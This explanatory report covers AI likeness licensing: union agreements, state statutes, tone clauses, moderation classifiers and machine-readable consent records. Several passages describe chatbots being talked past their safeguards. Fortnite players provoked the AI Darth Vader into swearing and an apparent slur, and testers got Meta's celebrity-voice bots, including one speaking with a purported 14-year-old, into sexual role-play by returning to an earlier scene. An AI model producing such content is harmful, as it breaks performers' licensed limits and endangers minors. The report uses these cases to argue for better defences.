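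In other respects, the games agreement is stricter than the one for commercials. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explain that a studio generally can't obtain consent for future games when it first hires a performer and has to negotiate for it later. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reported that consent automatically becomes invalid if the use no longer matches the original description. Davis+Gilbert note an exception for pre-production uses, such as temporary dialogue while a game is being built, which need no consent if the performer has already been hired for the game's franchise. The union was still resisting that exception in May 2025.

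### The 2026 film and television agreement

SAG-AFTRA's newest major agreement covers films, television and streaming from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of voting members approved it, on a turnout of 19.3%. Most of its replica terms close gaps in the 2023 agreement. The details come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

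The 2023 agreement defined "employment-based" replicas as those made with the performer's physical participation, which usually meant a scan. Studios can now build a replica from the footage they shot for the film. A studio could have argued that such a replica fell outside the definition, so the new agreement includes replicas made without a scan. Scanning became optional within three years of the 2023 agreement, and consent records will have the same problem if they refer to particular tools.

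The word "scripted" left another gap. Under the 2023 terms, a studio needed no consent for a replica performance or a digital alteration if the result stayed "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Suppose an actor films a scene in which a police officer refuses a bribe. The writers later decide that the officer should take it, and the studio alters the actor's face and voice to match. The studio could argue that the result is "as scripted" because it follows the new script. Under the 2026 agreement, "scripted" refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day they performed the scene, so changing the officer's decision now clearly requires consent.

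The rules on dubbing changed the most. In 2023 the studios kept the right to use a replica to make a performer speak another language without the performer's consent. The union defended this at the time by saying that its existing agreements already allowed dubbing. The new agreement requires consent, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 stays under the old rule even if the studio dubs it two years later.

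The skincare company's French version for Quebec would fall under the Commercials Contract instead, whose rules are less clear. The union's summary lists foreign-language voiceovers as permitted edits, but the yogurt examples treat a different accent as a change of physical traits, which needs consent. Another actor can therefore record the French voiceover, but it is doubtful that the company can use a clone of the original actor's voice without consent, so it should ask.

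The 2026 agreement bans producers outright from using a child's replica to depict the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. For adults, nudity depends on consent.

The agreement also sets a minimum fee for independently created replicas, which are those the producer didn't make for the film in question. For example, an actor might own a model of their voice and license it to a studio for a part. The 2023 terms required consent but left the fee entirely to bargaining. The studio must now pay at least the day performer rate, plus residuals (further payments to performers when a film is shown again or sold to new markets) where a human performance would have earned them.

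Studios must now also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. They don't have to volunteer it, so a performer who wants to know the reason may need to ask.

Under a rule dating from 2023, a studio hiring an actor can't obtain blanket consent to reuse the actor's replica in other films. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* describes one narrow exception, for projects planned together, such as a trilogy. The studio has to identify each film and describe how it will use the replica in each. The consent is valid for a later film only if the studio also hires the actor for that film or the actor has died. Without this last condition, a studio could use consent given for the first film to replace a living actor with a replica in the second.

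### Statutes that cancel vague clauses

Union agreements bind only the companies that sign them. California (Labor Code section 927) and New York (General Obligations Law section 5-302) have statutes on replica clauses, and these statutes cover both union and non-union performers. Illinois has a similar law.

The statutes work by taking away a permission. Under section 927, a clause in a contract for someone's personal or professional services is unenforceable, as far as new replica performances are concerned, if all of the following are true:

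- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union whose agreement expressly deals with replicas.

New York's section 5-302 follows the same pattern. If the clause is unenforceable, the company has no contractual permission for the replica, and the performer can rely on their likeness rights as if they had never agreed to the clause.

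Suppose an actor without a lawyer signs a contract that lets a company use their replica "for any purpose, in all media, forever". The actor can have the clause set aside because it doesn't specifically describe the uses. But a clause can be set aside only if all three conditions are met, so the same wording may stand if the actor's lawyer negotiated it. The legislators evidently saw the problem as unequal bargaining and assumed that good legal advice would be enough protection. That assumption is reasonable for a film star, but a lawyer can't foresee a generator's outputs any better than the client can.

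A talent agent probably doesn't count as a lawyer for this purpose, according to two litigators in Bloomberg Government's *Digital Replica Legislation Demands Precise Contract Language* (2025). The article warns companies against relying on deal memos from agents and managers. It also advises against catch-all wording and suggests that companies list the projects, sequels and marketing uses they can foresee.

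The statutes excuse a missing description if the use fits both the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original work. The litigators suggest asking whether the new performance is in a new medium, whether it has a different narrative or artistic context, and whether it is so offensive that the performer would have had to agree to it specifically. Replacing a mumbled word in an audiobook passes easily, but using the narrator's voice for a talking toy does not. The litigators noted that, as of March 2025, no court decisions showed where the line falls.

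The condition about work "in person" may cause more trouble. Suppose the skincare company generates 400 versions of an advertisement, each greeting viewers in a different town. The company could argue that it would never have booked the actor to record 400 greetings, so the replica did no work that the actor would otherwise have done. If a court accepted that, the statutes would protect performers least when their replicas produce the most material. A better reading is that, without the replica, the actor would have had to record the greetings for the company to have them in the actor's voice. SAG-AFTRA saw a similar danger in the games talks and tried to remove the words "in lieu of that Performer" from the employers' definition of a replica. Davis+Gilbert's description of the final agreement still includes the idea.

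The statutes would also have done little for Lehrman and Sage, whose agreements with Lovo had no replica clause to cancel.

A company that works with both union and non-union performers would probably find it simplest to use the union's form for everyone. Davis+Gilbert's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* (2026) recommends considering this, because a consent that meets the Commercials Contract will also satisfy the current laws in California, Illinois and New York.

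### Why the two sides settled on this much detail

SAG-AFTRA wants detail mainly because a performer who isn't present can't refuse a line. In the March 2025 comparison, the union explained that producers may choose whether to disclose certain information about a game when they hire someone in person, but must disclose it when they use a replica, to make up for the performer's "loss of agency".

SAG-AFTRA had also decided against seeking a total ban on AI, and detailed consent was the achievable alternative. Its *FAQs on AI* explains that federal labour law limits what a union can bargain over, and that a ban could have unintended consequences because the union can't control companies it has no agreement with.

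Producers wanted to protect ordinary editing, so the 2023 film agreement exempts changes for purposes such as noise reduction, wardrobe and continuity from its consent requirement. The union describes these exceptions as letting producers "fix it in post". They are reasonable, because a film contains thousands of small digital adjustments and it would be impractical to get a signature for each. Advertisers and game companies obtained similar exemptions.

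The game companies' other arguments are known mainly through the union's account, which is hardly neutral. According to the May 2025 comparison, the companies objected that they lose track of performances during development, except for voices and scripted cinematic scenes. They also argued that real-time dialogue is hard to measure and pay for by the line.

The difficulty, even if real, is a poor reason for looser consent. A company needs to know whose performance went into a character to check whether it has kept to that person's terms. It would need better records even if the law required no consent, if only to answer a performer who recognised their own voice.

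### Terms a machine could apply as written

Some of these terms have a definite answer once the right facts are on file. Others require judgment, however good the records are.

| Term | Could software apply it as written? |
|---|---|
| Same advertiser | Yes, if the record identifies the company |
| Production starts within the maximum period of use | Yes, if the software has the filming date |
| Consent to real-time generation | Yes |
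| Consent to dubbing (2026 film agreement) | Yes, from the filming date and the signed consent |
| No nude or sexual replica of a minor | Largely, given the person's age and a reliable check of the images |
| Same product line | Only if the parties list the products |
| Substantially as scripted | Partly |
| Within the reasonably specific description | No |
| Offensive to a reasonable person | No |
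| Consistent with the work's fundamental character | No |

Even easy terms can be impossible to enforce if a date is missing. The maximum period of use depends on when filming of the original commercial began, but the Digital Replica Rider has no field for this date, so a generator that received only the rider couldn't work out when the permission ends. Under the 2025 deal, payroll companies are supposed to report the first day of filming on the performer's session check.

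The 2026 definition of "scripted" shows how negotiators can make a vague term easier to check. Software can look up the script the performer had on the last day of filming and compare it with the new dialogue. It still has to determine whether a difference is substantial. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is presumably trivial, unless the plot depends on the day.

A capable language model could probably tell the magic carpet from the mountain. But the last three terms in the table depend on what an arbitrator or judge would find reasonable, and neither side has agreed to accept a model's answer instead. For these terms, a model's answer is best used to decide whether to proceed with a draft or ask the performer.

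Under the Commercials Contract, a producer who wants to create a synthetic performer by prompting a generator with a real performer's name, photograph or recording must first get that performer's consent and pay at least the minimum session fee. This rule suits software because a generator can check a prompt for a name much more easily than it can determine whether the finished face resembles someone. The equivalent rule in the 2023 film agreement is narrower. It applies only if the prompt includes the performer's name and a facial feature, and the result has a recognisable feature such as their eyes or nose.

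### Who is left uncovered

Performers who can't be recognised in the finished work have the weakest position. Under the games agreement, the result counts as a replica only if it is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, and Davis+Gilbert point out that the agreement doesn't define the phrase. Many game performers supply monster noises or body movements. A studio could train a model on an actor's distinctive way of moving, use the model to animate a lizard and argue that no replica exists. The union proposed identifying the performer from employment records, which would have been simple to check, but the employers had rejected this by March 2025. The 2023 film agreement has a comparable exception for scenes where the performer can't be recognised, such as when the character is masked.

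When a studio builds a replica from material outside the games agreement, such as a podcast interview, or by prompting a generator with someone's name, the agreement's rules apply only if the performer has worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years. An actor who had taken the last four years off would have to rely on state law.

Neither the film agreement nor the games agreement requires consent for an independently created replica when the First Amendment would protect the use as free speech. The main examples are satire, criticism and docudramas.

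Using performances to train AI is mostly a matter for the union rather than the individual actor, and neither provision below gives the actor a veto. Advertisers need SAG-AFTRA's consent before they use performances under the Commercials Contract to train a generative AI system. Film studios have a lighter duty under the 2026 agreement. A studio that is paid to license performances to an outside company for training a commercially available system must notify the union and discuss the license if asked.

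The 2023 film agreement sends covered performers' disputes to arbitration and limits the remedy to money, so an arbitrator applying those terms could award damages for an unauthorised scene but couldn't order the studio to cut it.

The consent rules in these agreements and statutes protect people who never signed anything only if a producer bound by the rules seeks to use their likeness. A teacher whose face appears in a stranger's advertisement has no replica clause to challenge or union agreement to invoke, and must rely on the right of publicity if their state recognises one.

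Performers in Britain lack even that fallback. English law has no general personality right, a right to control the use of one's own face and voice. A celebrity can sometimes sue for passing off if an advertisement falsely implies their endorsement, but an unknown voice actor would struggle to show the public reputation the claim requires. British performers therefore depend heavily on the contracts their agents and their union, Equity, can negotiate. The actors who signed the open letter of November 2026 are mostly famous enough to bargain for good terms on their own, and a statutory right would matter more to performers who aren't.

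## Limits on tone, character and subject matter

The skincare license requires a tone that is "warm and sincere". Software can check an advertisement's release date against a calendar and its product against a list, but it has nothing similar for checking sincerity. The same is true of many limits on character, meaning who the likeness appears to be (such as a doctor or a villain), and of some limits on subject matter.

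The same script can be spoken in different tones. "Well, that worked" is praise in a cheerful voice and mockery in a flat one. The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes customers of avatar platforms selecting a face, a language and a tone, such as serious or playful, then inserting the script. A check that reads only the script would treat both versions of the line alike.

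Editing can change the tone again after the generator has finished. Suppose the actor's likeness says, in a sincere tone, "I wish everyone started sooner," and the editor cuts to a close-up of an elderly woman's face. The cut makes the advertisement cruel, even though the line itself is kind.

The audience also infers what the person endorses. A recognisable person who reads out a government's achievements appears to support that government, even if every sentence is true and none begins with "I". As Binker Cosen points out, a replica can combine style, tone and content that the person never authored, so there may be no earlier work to compare the result with.

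Labelling also affects whether a use is acceptable. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* states that "Context matters" and allows for clearly labelled training and role-play. A bank could presumably have an avatar play a telephone scammer to train its staff. If the same video were posted on social media without the label, it might be a scam.

### The Darth Vader voice in Fortnite

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. The character spoke in an AI version of the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the Star Wars films and died in 2024. Google's Gemini model generated the replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech. Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice (Game File, *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). In its launch announcement, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered*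 (2025), Epic thanked his estate and quoted his family, who said he had wanted "fans of all ages" to keep experiencing the character.

The family's statement set no rules on language, but Epic's instructions to the model did. VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* listed the instructions, which barred romance, politics, religion and diet plans, and prohibited the character from saying or repeating any offensive word. If a player expressed sadness, Vader was to direct them to professional help and never call them weak.

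Players got past these instructions within 90 minutes of the feature's launch at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking what he ate, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. Vader repeated the swear words and added, "such vulgarity does not become you". Forty minutes later, another player posted a clip in which the character appeared to use an anti-gay slur, apparently after a question about British slang for cigarettes. Epic announced a fix for the swearing at 11:19 a.m. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said it had released the fix within 30 minutes of the incident. Epic also changed the response that had produced the apparent slur.

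Vader's swearing was in character, since scolding someone for bad language suits a pompous villain. The reply broke the rules only because it quoted the words it condemned. When a player agreed that an officially licensed Jeep in the game was uninspiring, Vader answered that he saw "little purpose in it". When asked about Spanish, he called it useful for smugglers. A word filter would have caught the swearing but allowed these two replies, because neither contains a barred word. Both also suit a villain, but Jeep's owner and Spanish-speaking players might reasonably dislike them.

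SAG-AFTRA also filed a labour charge over the character, but it alleged that the Fortnite company had replaced human voice actors without bargaining. The union did not object to estates licensing replicas.

### Meta's celebrity voices

Meta paid up to seven figures for the right to use the voices of Kristen Bell, Judi Dench, John Cena and others in its chatbots. It assured them that it would prevent sexually explicit conversations in their voices, according to people familiar with the deals cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025) describes the restriction as part of the stars' contracts.

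The chatbots had such conversations anyway, including one in Cena's voice with a test user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Some took on characters the actors had played, such as Bell's Princess Anna from Disney's film *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorised this and demanded that Meta stop. Bell could not have given permission to use Anna, because the character belongs to Disney.

Meta's staff noticed the problem first and raised it internally. The Wall Street Journal learned of their concerns and held hundreds of test conversations over several months. The bots often refused at first or steered younger users towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking the bot to return to the earlier scene.

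Meta called the tests manipulative and the scenario "hypothetical", but it still sharply reduced explicit audio in the licensed voices and blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main chatbot. South Carolina's attorney general cited the celebrity personas in a letter to the company that May (South Carolina Attorney General (2025)).

The likely cause, judging from the tests, is that Meta's celebrity voices ran under the same general rules as every other voice. Those rules banned explicit content but exempted romantic role-play, an exemption Meta had added to make its bots more engaging. If the celebrity voices did share these rules, nothing separately enforced the promise to the actors, and any relaxation of the rules also relaxed the limits on the licensed voices. A deployer should attach the stricter limit to the voice itself, so that it still applies when a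 product manager loosens the general rules.

Meta's safeguards are still unreliable. International Business Times UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) reports that 404 Media, a technology news site, found the company's newer Muse chatbot producing explicit role-play and images resembling real women. The case doesn't appear to involve licensed likenesses, so it is evidence only about Meta's filters.

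### Actors' avatars in propaganda and health scams

Some actors license their likeness to a platform's catalogue rather than to one advertiser. They spend half a day reading from a teleprompter in front of a green screen, and the platform's customers can then write scripts for the resulting "stock avatar".

The British actor Connor Yeates signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600. His avatar then appeared in videos promoting Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* describes how Dan Dewhirst's avatar played down Venezuela's economic troubles in an American accent. According to Digital Watch's *London-based company faces scrutiny for AI models misused in propaganda campaigns*, Synthesia had hired people like Yeates for corporate projects, and many of those affected learned of the propaganda only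 when journalists contacted them. Dewhirst said he might have lost clients, Futurism reported.

Synthesia moderated scripts at the time, but its head of corporate affairs, Alexandru Voica, told AFP that the videos got through partly because of a gap in enforcement for "factually accurate but polarising type content". A moderator checking only for false claims would have approved them. The company says it has since introduced new procedures.

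In October 2024, Adam Coy, an actor in New York, sold a company called MCM a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. His contract barred only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so the videos didn't violate it.

The South Korean actor Simon Lee found his likeness on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes as a surgeon or gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. He told AFP that he wouldn't have minded a nice advertisement, but that his contract kept him from getting these ones removed.

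Better moderation might have helped Yeates and Dewhirst, but it would not have helped Coy, because the contract gave a moderator no reason to stop the videos. A contract could rule out the doctor's coat in Lee's case with a one-sentence limit on character: the avatar may not appear as a member of a profession the actor doesn't belong to.

### Ways to write and apply a tone clause

The simplest method is a list of barred subjects. It takes little effort, and both people and software can apply it consistently. But a list covers only the subjects its drafters thought of, and nobody drafting the one in Coy's contract had thought of time travellers. Lists can also block harmless material. A ban on medical topics in the skincare license, for example, might block sensible advice such as "see a doctor if it stings".

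A list works better when it bars something the likeness does rather than a topic. Synthesia's *Platform Integrity*, a page of rules for its customers, prohibits content in which a stock avatar states an opinion, preference or experience as its own. This rule directly addresses false endorsement, and reviewers can apply it to subjects nobody foresaw. It would stop the skincare script in which the actor claims to have had raw skin for years, but it would also stop most of the licensed advertisements, since the company is paying the actor to recommend a cream. Synthesia avoids that conflict by prohibiting stock avatars in paid social media and television advertising.

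For an advertisement, the parties need a description of the tone they do want. They could write a rubric, a short set of criteria with example scripts on either side of the line. This is how the union's yogurt example makes "lightness" usable. The skincare license might include these:

| Line in the script | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Winter is hard on skin. Be kind to yours." | Accept | It is friendly to the viewer |
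| "Yes, the lid rolls under the sofa. They all do." | Accept | Nobody is the target of the joke |
| "You look tired. Have you considered a new face?" | Reject | The viewer is the target |
| "Your skin is running out of time." | Reject | It frightens people into buying |
| "Trust me, I'd know." | Ask the actor | Viewers may take it as the actor's own experience |

The two rejected lines are more useful examples than an obvious violation, such as the actor shouting abuse, because a well-meaning copywriter might write either line and think it warm enough.

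The parties can test the rubric before signing by having two people apply it separately to the same scripts. Most of these scripts should be borderline. If only 2% are off-tone, two people who each reject 2% at random will still agree about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²), so high agreement wouldn't show that the rubric works. Even a good rubric leaves out delivery and editing unless it includes recorded examples, and there will always be new jokes that resemble none of the old ones.

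Script approval avoids much of this by letting the actor or talent agent read each script. It comes closest to the control the actor had when every recording needed a booking. But at one minute each, 10,000 scripts would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The company could instead get approval for a template with blanks, such as a greeting that names the viewer's town, as long as it limits what can go in the blanks. A blank for the viewer's own message would let strangers write the actor's lines. Approval of the words doesn't cover a sarcastic reading or the shot that comes next, so the actor should also approve a finished sample of each template.

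To handle the volume of scripts, a deployer can use a classifier (a model that sorts material into categories) or a general language model to estimate how likely each script is to break the rubric. Limits written in plain language can go straight into this check, much as users of OpenAI's video app Sora could write restrictions for their own likenesses. Synthesia's classifiers learn partly from its past enforcement decisions and assess each script before any video is generated, according to Voica (2026), in *Why we're partnering with Cinder*. Blocking a bad video before it exists is better than trying to remove copies later, but a script doesn't show how the lines will be delivered, so a deployer that cares about tone should also score the finished audio and video. Neither check will reveal what the customer later puts next to the clip.

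Human reviewers are better than software at judging irony and context, and Synthesia sensibly uses them for appeals and ambiguous cases. However, they mostly see only what the software sends them, and a reviewer who knows the platform's general policy may never have seen the actor's license. Without the rubric, a reviewer deciding whether a video is "warm and sincere" can only give a personal opinion.

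A company making advertisements at scale probably needs several of these together. The skincare company could use the list for medical claims and politics, the rubric for automatic scoring, and a reviewer for whatever the software holds back. It should ask the actor to review only new templates and scripts that the reviewer is unsure about.

### Ten thousand scripts and one classifier

Suppose the skincare company writes 10,000 scripts and 2% of them, or 200, are off-tone. The classifier catches 90% of the off-tone scripts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800.

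| | Off-tone | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Released | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 20 released scripts are false allows, meaning the system permits a use the license doesn't cover. The 490 are false blocks, which stop a use the license does cover.

If about 2% of scripts break the limits, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also holds back about 5% of acceptable scripts, nearly three quarters of the scripts it holds back will be fine. Acceptable scripts are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct detections. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this classifier is right about 94.9% of scripts, while one that approved everything would be right about 98%.

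A person reviewing the 670 held scripts at two minutes each would need about 22 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. The reviewer can release most of the 490 acceptable scripts that were wrongly held, but never sees the 20 off-tone scripts that were not held. If the reviewer also mistakenly releases a tenth of the 180 off-tone scripts that were held, another 18 get out, for a total of 38.

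The company could use a stricter setting. Say it now catches 97% of off-tone scripts but flags 15% of the good ones. Six off-tone scripts get through instead of 20, and false blocks rise from 490 to 1,470. Each additional catch costs 70 additional false blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If *p* is the probability that a script is off-tone, *H* the harm of releasing an off-tone one and *C* the cost of holding a good one, the company should hold the script when

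*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If wrongly blocking an advertisement costs $5 of staff time and running an off-tone one does the actor $1,000 of harm, the company should hold any advertisement with more than about a 0.5% chance of being off-tone. Dougherty's threshold for evidence of consent varies with the stakes in the same way. The $1,000 figure is hard to set because the actor and the company will estimate the harm very differently.

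Synthesia's automated tools reviewed 11.58 million items in 2025 and removed 841,957, about 7%, according to Voica. Human reviewers removed another 70,272. Customers filed 12,450 appeals, and the company reversed its decision in about 31% of them. These figures cover all its policies, not just those on tone. They don't show how often the company wrongly blocked content, because there was only about one appeal for every 73 removals, and a customer with a deadline may rewrite the script instead of appealing. They also don't include an estimate of how many violations got through.

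### Who should bear each error

If the classifier wrongly blocks a script, the licensee loses some time but can usually recover by changing a line or asking for a review. Wrongly allowing a script harms the performer, who may not find out for months and can't make viewers forget what they saw. The performer also had no part in choosing the classifier or writing the script.

The people who decide how strict the filter is have an incentive to make it too lenient. A platform's customers notice every false block and complain about it, but its actors seldom notice a false allow unless a journalist or a relative finds the video. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, says that the company deliberately made its early filters strict, that they wrongly blocked some legitimate work, and that it is now trying to reduce such mistakes. This does not imply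 bad faith, and Synthesia keeps tighter rules for avatars based on paid actors. But a deployer that adjusts its filter mainly in response to appeals will tend to loosen it, because appeals come from people whose videos were blocked.

The license can correct for this by requiring the licensee to pay a fixed sum for each off-tone advertisement it publishes, whether or not anyone was careless, and to take the advertisement down. Lee had no such right. The licensee could recover part of the money from the deployer if the deployer had promised to apply the rubric and failed to. With a fixed sum, *H* is no longer a matter of opinion, and the licensee has its own financial reason to choose a suitable setting.

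The licensee should bear the burden of false blocks as part of producing in bulk, provided that the deployer makes them easy to fix. Synthesia used to block customers from accessing a rejected video and its earlier versions, but now lets them edit and resubmit it. It still won't tell them which part of a script caused the rejection, according to its *Content moderation FAQs*. Withholding the reason may make the filter harder to evade, but it makes little sense for a tone rubric that both parties wrote, because an honest copywriter needs to know which line was flagged as unkind.

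### Live conversation

Nobody can approve the script of a live conversation in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. A stranger, rather than the licensee, writes half of the dialogue and may be trying to embarrass the character. The games agreement requires disclosure of sensitive content, but this won't stop a player from provoking a character into swearing.

The volume is also much greater. If one reply in 10,000 is off-tone and players hear a million replies a day, there will be 100 bad ones daily, and people will record and share the worst.

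In systems like Epic's, one model writes the reply as text and another turns it into speech, so a filter can check the text before anyone hears it, though this adds a short delay. The filter should also check the earlier conversation, because a reply that looks harmless alone may continue a harmful scene. Testers got round Meta's refusals this way, by going back to a previous scene.

The deployer can also let the character leave. Epic told Game File that if a player keeps trying to make Vader break his instructions, he eventually quits the player's squad and can't rejoin for that session. This solution is good because it suits the character and makes repeated attempts more tedious. But it did not prevent the first clip, which may be the one that spreads when the voice is famous.

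Players took about 90 minutes to make the character swear, so a few people paid to provoke it for a day before release would very probably have found the problem. Synthesia has had outside testers write scripts meant to break six of its content policies. A license for live use should give the performer or estate a similar trial, with the right to delay the launch if the trial goes badly.

Conversations are harder to review afterwards, partly for the sake of players' privacy. Disney said that Epic stores neither the audio nor the transcripts of conversations with Vader, although players can report what he says. Not keeping records protects players, many of whom are children, but it also means that the Jones family couldn't read through a week of replies to see whether they liked them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the character's side of conversations that a player or filter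 has flagged, provided the deployer removed personal details first.

Epic has been more careful with its next version. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced a tool that lets outside developers create talking characters. Its rules prohibit characters designed to give medical or mental health guidance or to act as romantic partners. Because these prohibitions concern a character's purpose, Epic can check for violations by reading the developer's description before any conversation takes place. Developers also could not publish games that used the tool during its experimental phase.

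Some live uses don't need open conversation. Much of what Vader told players was tactical information, such as the distance to the storm or the location of nearby loot. A performer could approve a few hundred sentences with blanks for the numbers, and the model would choose among them. Players would lose open conversation, such as arguments about Jeeps, but they would still hear the voice, and it could say nothing the performer hadn't approved.

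### Whether tight control ruins the license

Licensees object that a replica that can say only safe things isn't worth paying for. Meta's history gives this some support. The Wall Street Journal reported that at a hacker conference in 2023, Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its competitors' but also more boring. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, was unhappy that the team was being too cautious, and Meta loosened the rules. Even the Vader clips may have been good publicity for Fortnite.

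Synthesia is the main counterexample. It sells to more than 60% of the Fortune 100, and The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) describes its safety rules as a commercial asset, because a bank can't use a platform known for deepfakes. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tested several video tools, Synthesia's blocked political propaganda and investment scams that several competitors' tools produced. But its customers mostly want training videos and internal announcements, where viewers don't expect wit, so its success doesn't show that a comedian's replica would sell under the same rules.

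The false blocks could be more damaging than their small number makes them seem. In the invented example, the classifier wrongly holds 5% of acceptable scripts, which any company could tolerate. But those 490 scripts probably wouldn't be a random selection, because software that looks for unkindness will mistake irony and teasing for it. If 600 of the acceptable scripts are jokes and the classifier holds 300 of them, the company loses half its jokes even though the overall error rate is still 5%. Before agreeing to a filter, a licensee should ask for its error rate on the kind of material it most wants to make.

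The objection holds for vague clauses and crude filters, which push a cautious company towards blandness because it can't tell where the limit is. A precise clause can leave more room. Vader may threaten, belittle and gloat, as long as he doesn't swear or insult players for who they are. A performer who wants to permit riskier material can charge more for it. Meta's celebrities had refused sexual content, and honouring that one limit seems unlikely to have made their voices useless for planning holidays or talking about sport.

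## Consent records that software can read

The skincare license is a signed document, and the video generator that must operate within its terms has no access to it. Before software can apply the terms, somebody has to turn the document into a consent record, a structured statement of what a person permits. Each term gets its own labelled field, so a program can look up the end date without interpreting a paragraph.

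Structured consent records are useful even though language models now read contracts well, because they give more consistent answers. Two models may read "the company's moisturiser line" differently, whereas a list of seven named creams gives the same answer every time. In writing the list, the actor and the company also discover their disagreement about sunscreen before anyone makes a video. RSL Media, a nonprofit that has since opened a public database of people's AI permissions, gave a weaker reason in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It wrote that AI can read a contract, "but it does not obey it". That is true, but a generator can ignore a structured record just as easily.

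### The skincare license as data

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a general format for such records, endorsed by the World Wide Web Consortium. The news industry has its own version, RightsML, which the standards body IPTC (2018) maintains.

An ODRL agreement identifies the party granting the rights (the assigner), the party receiving them (the assignee) and the thing they concern (the target). It also lists rules. A permission allows an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a duty is something the assignee must do, such as pay a fee. A constraint narrows a rule by comparing a property of the planned use with a value, for example "territory is part of Canada".

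The target is usually a work, such as a photograph. In a likeness license, the target is a person's face or voice, so the record also needs a subject, the person depicted. The subject is also the assigner in the skincare license, but the two would differ if an estate had signed.

Here is the license in a simplified form of ODRL. Programs would normally exchange it in a stricter notation such as JSON, a common text format for data. *ODRL Version 2.1 JSON Encoding* (Öberg, Myles and Ai, 2015) defines a JSON notation for an earlier version of ODRL.

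```
AGREEMENT     skincare-01, version 1
Subject       the actor
Assigner      the actor
Assignee      the skincare company
Target        the actor's face and voice
Status        active (confirm before each use)
If rules clash, the prohibition wins

PERMISSION    generate a performance and publish it
  product     is part of   the company's moisturiser line   <- needs a list
  medium      equals       paid online video advertisement
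  territory   is part of   United States, Canada
  date        from         2026-03-01
  date        to           2027-02-28
  tone        equals       warm and sincere                 <- needs judgment

PROHIBITION   do the same, if the content
  includes    a medical claim                               <- needs judgment
  includes    politics                                      <- needs judgment

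DUTY          none in the license
```

The dates, medium and territory are easy to encode but still require small decisions. For example, "United States, Canada" could mean where the viewers are or where the company uploads the video. The actor presumably cares about where the viewers are.

The line about clashing rules is easy to forget. An advertisement in which the actor says the moisturiser cures eczema satisfies every constraint in the permission, except perhaps the one on tone, but it also falls under the prohibition on medical claims. Under ODRL, such a conflict voids the whole record, which neither party would want, unless the record says how to resolve it.

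Software can check the product line once the parties list the creams, but the tone field can at best point to the rubric of sample lines. Marking the tone field as a matter of judgment stops a simple program from treating the term as satisfied just because a marketing employee typed "warm and sincere" into the request.

Whoever fills in the record has to interpret the contract. If the company's staff compile the product list in July 2026, after the sun cream has joined the line, they will probably include it, settling the dispute in a data field that the actor never sees. The actor or talent agent should therefore approve the record as well as the contract, and the contract should specify which prevails if they differ. The license has no term on training another model, so the record shouldn't include one just because the form has a field for it.

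ODRL also has a standard duty to obtain consent before acting. The parties could attach it to any script with an invented story about the actor's life and name the talent agent as the contact.

The status can't safely be stored in the record alone, because a copy made in March will still read "active" in July even if the actor withdrew permission in May. Software has to check a current source. Biometric Update's *ISO standard for consent management finished, made available for free* describes an international standard for consent records, but that standard concerns consent to process personal data. It would suit a company documenting that the actor agreed to a face scan. The skincare record has to govern what the company makes with the scan afterwards.

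### Where to keep the record

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that automated crawlers should avoid. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a newer open standard, adds terms for AI. RSL Standard's *The content rights standard for the Internet* gives an example in which one line in robots.txt points to a separate license file that permits AI training in return for a subscription.

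These instructions apply to a location, so if a fan copies the actor's portrait from the talent agency's site to a forum, the forum's instructions apply to the copy, and the actor probably has no say in those. Crawlers may also ignore the instructions. Hutiri and colleagues cite research showing that compliance falls as the instructions become more restrictive, that many bots seldom check the file, and that some pose as other bots with wider access.

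The record can instead travel inside the file as metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture or sound. The RSL Standard gives an example of an e-book with its license embedded. A copied file keeps its metadata at first, but Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse point out in *Content ARCs* that many social networks strip it out on upload. A screenshot doesn't include the metadata either.

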